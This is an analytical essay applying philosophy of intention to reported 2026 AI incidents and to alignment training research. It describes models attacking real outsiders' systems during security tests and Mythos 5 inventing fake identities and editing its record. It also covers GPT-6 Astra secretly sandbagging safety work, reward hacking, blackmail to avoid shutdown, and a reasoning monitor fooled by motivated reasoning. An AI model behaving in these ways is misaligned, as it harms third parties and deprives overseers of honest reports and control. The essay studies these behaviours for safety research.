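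In the bomber case, staying home is the default and the children's survival is the protected variable, so the method scores each raid as if the children lived. On that assumption the terror raid cannot bring victory and scores −1, so a program trained this way would stay home. The tactical raid still scores 5, so the program would fly it. These verdicts match those of double effect, but double effect also requires the harm to be proportionate, and the method does not. Because it treats the children as alive whatever the program does, it removes the program's reason to avoid killing them as well as its reason to kill them. The tactical raid would score 5 even if the designers set the penalty for the deaths at 1,000.

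Farquhar and colleagues recognise that a program can still affect a protected variable as a side effect. They therefore recommend the method only where the variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens when pressed the right way in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people are exposed to conflicting influences all the time. A children's hospital next to a target is not stable, because an attack on the target is likely to harm it. Nobody yet has a general way to prove that a variable is stable.

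The method also depends on the diagram. If the designers protect the children's lives but treat looking dead as a separate effect of the blast, the terror raid scores 5 again. Beyond a single step, experiments generally cannot measure how much of an action's effect runs along each path, so developers have to rely on a causal model that may be wrong. A trained system also may not pursue the score it was trained on. The first CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run to the end of the level.

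## Working out what AI systems intended in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had to find secret information in a simulated network. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online, and they attacked outsiders' systems. Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because the models had kept writing that everything around them was a simulation. If they believed this, they were like a man who shoots at what he takes for a dummy, and most of the fault lay with whoever put a real person there.

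Anthropic took this back in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026. It now thought the models had leaned towards calling the internet simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs when it had only Claude's word for them.

The three models went wrong in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that outside machines installed, then used a login obtained that way to enter a real company's database. An internal research model lost access to its assigned target and attacked neighbouring systems instead, stopping when it recognised a real company's name. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted an account.

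### Lessons from a chimp

A year earlier, in *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had warned against reading intentions into transcripts. Many of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers had relied heavily on anecdotes, attributed human traits to the apes too readily, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. In one famous anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She may have invented a compound word or simply named the water and then the bird.

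A striking passage from a model's chain of thought has the same weakness. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether the model would have written something similar if it had lacked the suspected motive.

Summerfield and colleagues worried mainly about people who read plots into transcripts. In July, Anthropic mistakenly read an innocent belief into one. Both mistakes come from treating what a model wrote as a direct report of why it acted. The September investigation was better mostly because it made comparisons, using four methods.

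### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

The simplest method is to read the chain of thought. Mythos 5 wrote that a website's defences against bots smelled "like the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be an attack on real people and not okay, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

To find out whether this was an honest misreading, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. So it could interpret the evidence correctly but rarely did so while working on the task.

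Some of this gap may have been reasonable. The instructions had told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, and anyone who starts with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence to conclude that they aren't in one. The copies saw the evidence without that background. But the background can't easily explain why Mythos 5 treated so many signs of reality as proof of how elaborate the simulation was. Models also leave things out of their written reasoning, so a doubt may have influenced Mythos 5 even if it didn't write it down.

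The investigators also stopped the transcripts at many points and questioned Mythos 5. Soon after it committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect the real world. That figure later fell to nearly zero and was still near zero when Mythos 5 published the software, even though evidence of real-world effects had been growing. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of them.

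Answers like these depend on how the model is asked. Asking "What's going on?" often got a different reply from asking directly about the internet. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its reply was a private note the operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. Anscombe's question "Why?" assumes that the person answering usually knows her reasons and will give them, and either assumption could fail with Mythos 5.

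### Replaying the transcript with different evidence

In a third method, the investigators went back to a point in the transcript, changed the evidence, and let the model continue from there to see whether it acted differently. This method doesn't rely on the model's account of itself. Ward and colleagues' test for intention is similar, but it guarantees an outcome, whereas most of the investigators' edits changed what the model had reason to believe.

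In replays of the moment when Mythos 5 was about to adopt its plan, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share in which it wrote that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, whichever evidence it saw. This is the best evidence against the July verdict. If Mythos 5 had gone ahead because it thought nobody could get hurt, doubts about that should have made it act less often.

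A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica had more effect. When one line of output included this statement, Mythos 5 never continued with its original method of publishing the software, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have been willing to risk harming outsiders, but mostly unwilling when told outright that they were real.

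Timing mattered too. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". It makes the results harder to interpret, because each replay begins well into the task, and some of what the model does next may just continue what is already in the transcript. Another model also simulated the outside systems' responses, so the replays did not exactly reproduce the original situation.

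### Looking at the activations

The fourth method is to examine activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, translates them into a paragraph of ordinary English. Another measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word.

The first tool picked up a signal that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called it simulated. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the second tool found slightly more activity associated with words like "probably" and "perhaps" than in a comparison sample (11.6% of positions against 8.2%). Both results suggest doubts that Mythos 5 did not write down.

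But the autoencoder can produce false descriptions. It also described some of Mythos 5's answers as "building a justification for continuing", but Mythos 5 was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the description may have reflected the text rather than a hidden motive. Anthropic regards these results as weak evidence and says it trusts the reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience with them. That caution about new tools is reasonable, but it gives the most weight to the kind of evidence that misled the company in July.

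### Three models compared

The replays and questions gave the three models quite different profiles:

| | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wrote about its targets | They were simulated | They were simulated, until it recognised a real company | They were real but part of the exercise |
| How it checked | No systematic tests | Many tests, which it misread | It almost never asked who had given permission |
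| Effect of more evidence that they were real | None, unless the evidence was unambiguous | It sometimes stopped | None |

In July the research model had looked the best of the three. Forkast quotes Anthropic's report from that month, which praised the model for recognising a real target and "stopping without being prompted". But when the investigators replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays. When they replaced the company's name with a fictional one, it never did. So the real name did affect the model's behaviour, but the decision to stop seems to have been largely luck. The model deserves little praise for that one decision, since it usually carried on when put in the same situation.

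When the investigators changed the AI system's instructions so that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four steps of losing its target.

Proof that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, as one would expect, since the model already believed it was. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unedited replays. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read pages or data. A note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. When asked whether it was authorised, the model said yes 75% of the time, but when asked exactly who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had.

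### Why recklessness and not malice or mistake

Anthropic calls the models' conduct "recklessness", meaning a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign of malice. The models never gave up the exercise for some other goal, and did not try to hide what they had done. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found only in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to quit eight times, but the quit command did not work, and it ended up breaking into an outsider's machine. It is hard to believe that the model wanted to hurt anyone.

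It was not simply a mistake either. A mistake excuses people best when they took reasonable care and had no warning, and Mythos 5 had plenty of warning. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real internet or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

Recklessness describes Mythos 5 better than Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays, and a clear sign that it had no permission usually stopped its more aggressive actions. With respect to permission, that looks more like negligence, which the law treats as the next less culpable mental state.

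Calling the models reckless also doesn't explain what they were aiming at. Mythos 5 was waiting for its assigned target to install the software, so the first installations by outsiders were a side effect. But the model entered the company's database as a means of getting further with its task. It did so intentionally under the description "a database in this exercise" but perhaps not under "a stranger's database". It was reckless about whether the second description was true.

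### Inventing people to persuade a real one

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate case from the same summer. AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models, this time deliberately allowing internet access. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

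In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so Anthropic's September finding that its models had not hidden anything does not apply here. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

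AISI wrote in August that nobody had told the model to deceive and that deception had emerged "as a by-product of pursuing the task". But the deception was a means to completing the task, because Mythos 5 needed the maintainer to believe that independent people supported the code. It also changed its story when the first version failed. Both are among Bratman's marks of intention. If Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was simulated, it still intended to deceive him, but most of what was wrong with that intention would be gone, as it is when an actor lies to another character on stage. How wrong the intention was therefore depends largely on whether Mythos 5 thought he was real. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model wrote that the website hosting the project was probably "genuinely real", yet it still treated the developers as part of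 the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added up to 16 clarifications to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The researchers then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued the attack or prepared one in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still did so in three of 25.

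This is worse than Anthropic's result, where a single clear line stopped Mythos 5 from carrying out its original plan. One possible reason is that Anthropic's line came right before the next step, while AISI's clarifications were spread through a long summary, where the model's tendency to continue what it was doing could override them.

If a person told us that an attack would hurt someone and then carried it out, we would say that he acted knowingly, not just recklessly. That conclusion is less secure here because the answers and the attacks came from separate continuations of the same transcript, so the copy that attacked may never have considered the question the other copy answered correctly. Among the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the replays in which a model attacked. They suggest that Mythos 5's safety training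 may carry over better to direct questions than to long and difficult tasks.

They also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and looked at its arguments. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, but many human programmers use such assistants. In 17%, it argued that the maintainer could not be an outsider because a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on one. This argument assumes that the exercise had authorised the attack.

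All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found pointed towards a simulation, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did. The researchers conclude that it was probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its wish to finish the task affected its conclusions. A model that was merely bad at weighing evidence should sometimes have erred in the other direction. Motivated reasoning also makes intentions harder to monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of reckless conduct, and it missed the earlier Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that no real harm was possible.

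### Reasons for not attacking

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 new simulated scenarios to see how often eight models would attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Opus 5 in 1%. Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The models that didn't attack gave different reasons. Opus 5.5 mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 had an equally clean record but mainly cited practical obstacles, which makes it look like Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest only while cheating is unprofitable. It might attack if the obstacles were removed.

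Even the better reason may not fully explain the newer Claude models' behaviour. They often suspected that their conduct was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, so they may have improved or may have recognised a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. This was true in these simulations, so its 32% rate may overstate what it would do to real people. Its attacks were still outside the task's limits.

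### A scruple that the model kept to itself

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a report on the same OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when asked to help with some safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

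The drop coincided with ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade the systems that monitor them, which a conscientious person might well hesitate to do. OpenAI itself thinks that openly refusing many such tasks would arguably have been right.

So the motive may have been decent, but the method was to do bad work and pass it off as an honest attempt, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed. Aquinas would say that a good end cannot make the act good, just as it can't for a man who steals to give alms. We can see what is wrong without accepting his whole theory. A refusal lets researchers argue, change the task or give it to someone else, while hidden sabotage leaves them relying on results they would reject if they knew how the model had produced them.

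The doubts may also not have caused the poor work. The model could have produced them alongside it, much as Mythos 5 produced arguments for a simulation alongside its attacks. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. A replay could help test this by keeping the description "safety research" but changing the details so that nothing about the task was ethically doubtful. If the work stayed bad, conscience would be a poor explanation.

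### Planting opposed beliefs

The investigators of these incidents had to start from what had happened, but most of what a model does could come from several different goals. A model that does what its user asks may be trying to help the user or to score well with the grader, the person or program that marks its answers in training. Nobody can tell which as long as the grader rewards what users want.

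Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one action and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which action it took. Later versions more often took the action they had been taught the grader would reward.

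This avoids the main weakness of the July verdict because it relies on what the models did rather than what they said about their aims. But teaching a model new beliefs may change more than its beliefs, and a model can repeat a planted fact without using it to make decisions. Still, if the models were ignoring the planted facts, it would be hard to explain why later versions increasingly sided with the grader. A sceptic could still say that the later versions did not want a high score and had only become better at acting on whatever information predicts one. Dennett would consider that enough to attribute the goal to them.

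## Training AI systems on the same behaviour with different reasons

Højmark and colleagues gave models different beliefs and watched what they did. Other researchers have trained models on examples of the same behaviour but varied the reason given for it. This is like showing two groups of cadets the same record of a bombing raid, giving each group a different reason why the pilot flew it, and then watching how the cadets behave on other missions.

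### Insecure code with and without an excuse

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. In these examples, an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code, which hackers could exploit, though the users haven't asked for it and the assistant doesn't warn them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, giving dangerous medical advice and lying about facts. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others.

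Betley and colleagues then kept the assistant's answers the same but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as showing it to students in a class on secure programming. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching purpose explains the assistant's behaviour without any malicious intention. Someone who secretly put the same code into a stranger's program would probably mean harm.

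The code is the same in both sets of examples, but the first user unknowingly ends up with a program that hackers can break into, while the teacher gets what she asked for. Scanlon could condemn giving the first user this code without mentioning the assistant's intention. The experiment therefore has the same limit as his hospital cases, since it changes the circumstances along with the likely reason.

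### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed a similar technique in *Inoculation Prompting*. They add an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave the instruction out when they test the model. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When each example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later wrote in capitals much of the time but almost never in Spanish.

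For the insecure code, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Models trained with it still wrote insecure code when the instruction was gone, but they showed hardly any emergent misalignment. The same instruction worked on two other sets of examples. One showed an assistant cheating on its tasks, and the other showed an assistant with odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. (Surprisingly, training on the odd tastes also made models misaligned.)

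Tan and colleagues propose that a model "perceives" malign intent in the examples and shifts its general character to match. The instruction accounts for the examples without malice, so the model has less need to change. Similarly, an actor who plays a murderer because the script calls for it gives nobody a reason to think he is violent.

A reason doesn't have to be good to protect the model. Teaching a class is a decent reason to write insecure code and being malicious and evil is a terrible one, but both prevented most of the damage. Each ties the behaviour to a particular request or role, so the model can learn it without changing how it behaves everywhere else.

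Tan and colleagues also offer a more general explanation that does not mention intentions. If the instruction has already made a behaviour likely, the examples are less surprising, and training puts less pressure on the model to change overall. This also explains the Spanish answers, which involved no malice. The two explanations are compatible, since an evil assistant would be expected to write insecure code. Under either explanation, the content of the instruction matters. Telling the model that its code often contained subtle errors gave protection, but a similarly worded instruction that did not mention errors gave none.

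### Permission to cheat

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result for reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a program can pass a test by quitting before the test has checked anything. Models that learned such tricks during reinforcement learning went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When models were told during training that hacking was acceptable, they still hacked, but Dubiński and colleagues report that the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

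Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, confirmed this with Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. They gave it coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. Models with permission to cheat learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to. But a team at AISI found no measurable benefit from such permission in the models it tested.

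Jose and Stastny also tried teaching the reason beforehand. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents arguing that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards, the model's answers favoured reward hacking even when someone argued against it. But when it then learned to hack, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. On a combined score where higher is worse, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them between 0.25 and 0.36.

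Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened a link between hacking and misbehaviour that the model had already learned from ordinary text. Creating a new link was easier. After reading that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their results, a model that learned to hack did judge actions that way more often when answering ethical questions. They tested only one model, and a company could use far more documents. Still, the result is a reason to doubt a model's account of its own reasons. The model could state and defend the approved reason for hacking, but that reason did not determine what else it learned from hacking.

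O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success. They invented a symbol, taught a model that bad behaviour was allowed only where the symbol appeared, and then trained it to give risky advice with the symbol present. Without the symbol, the model gave bad advice in 21% of answers, compared with 49% for a model that had not learned the symbol's meaning. But ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well, and the results did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model.

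### Misalignment that comes back

In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues found that some of the misalignment these methods seemed to prevent was only hidden. They trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code written for teaching, and the model behaved well on the usual test questions. But when they introduced the same questions as material for a class, about 7% of its answers were misaligned, even though they had instructed it not to include deliberate errors. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%.

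Their most revealing test used 90 harmless questions and answers that fit Adolf Hitler's life, such as one naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Models trained on these and ordinary examples claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same unusual format as the training questions. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training mostly prevented this. But models trained this way claimed to be Hitler almost every time when the researchers repeated the instruction after training. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

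If the models had treated the instruction purely as a reason for the behaviour, the opposite instruction should have stopped it. They seem to have learned partly that certain words go with being Hitler. As a possible explanation, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour everywhere and local personas for particular contexts. The effects of training spread widely if it changes the default persona, but are more likely to stay in one context if it changes a local one. Training with an inoculation prompt might therefore leave the default persona unchanged and store the bad behaviour in a local persona, which similar wording can bring back.

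Including written reasoning in the training examples may reduce misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that described answering wrongly as a game. When they later repeated the instruction and asked about other subjects, 18.4% of the model's answers were misaligned. The figure was 3.1% when the training examples came from a model that had reasoned before answering and included its reasoning, and 6.3% when they used that model's answers with the reasoning removed. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than training on the reasoning, perhaps the format of the examples.

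### Good actions with good reasons

The same question arises about good behaviour. In tests from 2025, AI models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, which chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in 22% of test runs. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant does nothing wrong. This only reduced the rate to 15%.

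They then produced new examples by telling the assistant to think carefully about ethics and be open about its uncertainty. They removed this instruction before training, so the model saw only the resulting answers. The assistant still did nothing wrong, but it now more often explained why. Tempted to alter performance data, for example, it wrote that this would be falsifying records. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%. (The explanations were part of the visible answer, not a hidden chain of thought.)

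| Training examples | Amount of text (millions of tokens) | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good actions in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| Good actions with ethical reasoning | 29 | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

The last row is the most impressive because in these examples a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The model could not simply copy these examples in the test, so it must have learned something more general.

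What the model learned is less certain. The examples with and without reasoning show assistants making the same choice, but they also differ in other ways, such as how much they discuss honesty and rules. Kutasov and colleagues also had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the principles that Anthropic wants it to follow. When they skipped this step, misconduct rose to 19%, although the original answers had also come from a model told to respect those principles. So giving reasons is not enough. The reasons may have to be good ones, or the rewriting may have improved the answers in some other way.

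Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7, a later model, still caused one of the incidents disclosed in July. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that the methods would not stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encouraged that.

### Two explanations for the same taste in cheese

The cleanest experiment is in *Model Spec Midtraining* by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), who tested whether a stated reason could determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. They trained two copies of a small language model, each on a different set of documents about how the model was supposed to behave. One set explained that the model preferred certain cheeses because they were affordable, and the other because they were American. Both copies then learned from identical conversations, in which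 an assistant says, for example, that it prefers cream cheese to Brie.

The copies were then tested on other subjects. The one that had read about affordability preferred cheaper art, clothes and transport, while the one that had read about America took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The difference was weaker in copies that read the documents but skipped the cheese conversations, so the documents alone did not produce all of it. The two copies therefore learned different things from the same conversations, depending on which explanation they had read first.

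Li and colleagues then trained models on documents that explained why a model should accept being replaced, and afterwards on ordinary conversations. In tests like Anthropic's blackmail scenario, this reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on conversations that included a chain of thought, without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. With enough of these conversations, however, the second model did about as well without the documents.

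Reasons taught this way do not always last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also examined training on documents about how AI systems behave. According to Jose and Stastny, the benefits often disappeared after further training and did not extend to more realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning. This was an easier test, however, because the reinforcement learning was also meant to make the model less harmful.

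Training can also spread good behaviour to new situations without separately teaching the reasons for it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and caution in realistic conversations. These conversations made up only 5% of the training, but the model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 tests of other kinds. When all the added conversations were about health, it still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health. So the small gain from good actions alone in Anthropic's experiment may be due to the similarity of its examples as well as their lack of reasons.

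### Different futures for the same act

These experiments are strong evidence that the reason attached to a behaviour affects what a model will do elsewhere, which is the predictive role Scanlon allows intention to have. It does not follow that a worse reason makes the behaviour itself worse. Both cheese models recommend cream cheese, and nobody is better or worse off for hearing it from one model rather than the other. The models behave differently only when someone asks about something else, just as McMahan's two pilots would act differently only if the enemy moved the children.

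There was something wrong with the insecure code from the start, as someone might argue from emergent misalignment, but the deception of the user is enough to explain it. If models trained on the teacher's examples had started praising Nazis instead, we would stop using those examples for training, but we would not conclude that it is wrong to write insecure code for a class. The results also do not refute double effect, because its defenders never claimed that a bad intention must spread to other acts.

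The experiments also provide little evidence about moral worth, although Li and colleagues informally describe their aim as getting models to do "the right thing for the right reasons". If a model behaves better after training on an explanation, that is some evidence that it responds to what makes an act right, as Arpaly requires for moral worth. But the model might instead have learned what kind of character it is supposed to sound like.

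Developers have a strong reason to care which explanations accompany the code in training data, because those explanations help predict how a model will behave. Two training sets can contain the same code with different explanations, and produce one model that is safe to release and another that is not. One training method is then better than the other, but it is better because of its results.

### Rewards, rules and explanations

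When a developer rewards only outcomes, such as passing a test, the model has to find its own way to reach them, and cheating may be the easiest. One remedy is to remove the test's loopholes. When Jose and Stastny did this with their coding problems, the model neither learned to hack nor became more misaligned. Another remedy is to reward the steps as well as the outcome. In one of the conversations that Jagadeesh and colleagues used, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes. The model scores well by proposing the least risky way to do this, limiting any software update to a few robots, and admitting what could still go wrong.

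A developer who grades a model's steps can also grade its chain of thought, but penalising the model for stating bad reasons may teach it to hide them and act on them anyway. The documents that Li and colleagues used offer a way to avoid this. Training on them together with conversations that had no chain of thought worked better than training on the chain of thought alone, at least with moderate amounts of data. A developer could then leave the model's reasoning untrained and still learn something by reading it.

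Developers must also decide whether to write rules or explain values. Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude was a list of principles. In January 2026 the company replaced it with a long document that explains why Claude should behave as the company intends. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand these reasons to exercise good judgment in new situations. But Anthropic keeps some firm rules, and thinks they make most sense where errors would be very serious or where flexibility would encourage manipulation.

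Li and colleagues tested this choice by writing three documents with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third added many more detailed rules. Both longer versions led to better behaviour than the bare rules, so the results do not show that rules fail. But explanations had an advantage when models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify harm, as they sometimes did. One model did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations. Holton's dieters, by contrast, did better without a stated reason, perhaps because they needed protection from temptation, whereas the models needed to know what the rules were for.

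OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has moved partly in the same direction. OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new structure is meant to explain why a model should act as it does. But *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that the values are still rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character.

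The companies also differ over how far a model should act on its own view of what is good. OpenAI does not want to train models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's idea of what benefits society, because OpenAI would then be making moral judgments for everyone. Its approach relies more on the user's intentions, but users can cause harm they did not intend. Under the Model Spec, models should therefore control side effects and tell people about them, though Mowshowitz notes that the October version lets users explicitly override this.

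Anthropic's approach has a different difficulty. A model that has learned why its rules exist may also find reasons to object to a task and could act on them in secret, as GPT-6 Astra may have done when it did poor work on safety research. The instruction that gave Kutasov and colleagues their best results with dilemmas addressed this by telling the assistant to argue openly against rules it found unjust but to leave the final decision to humans.
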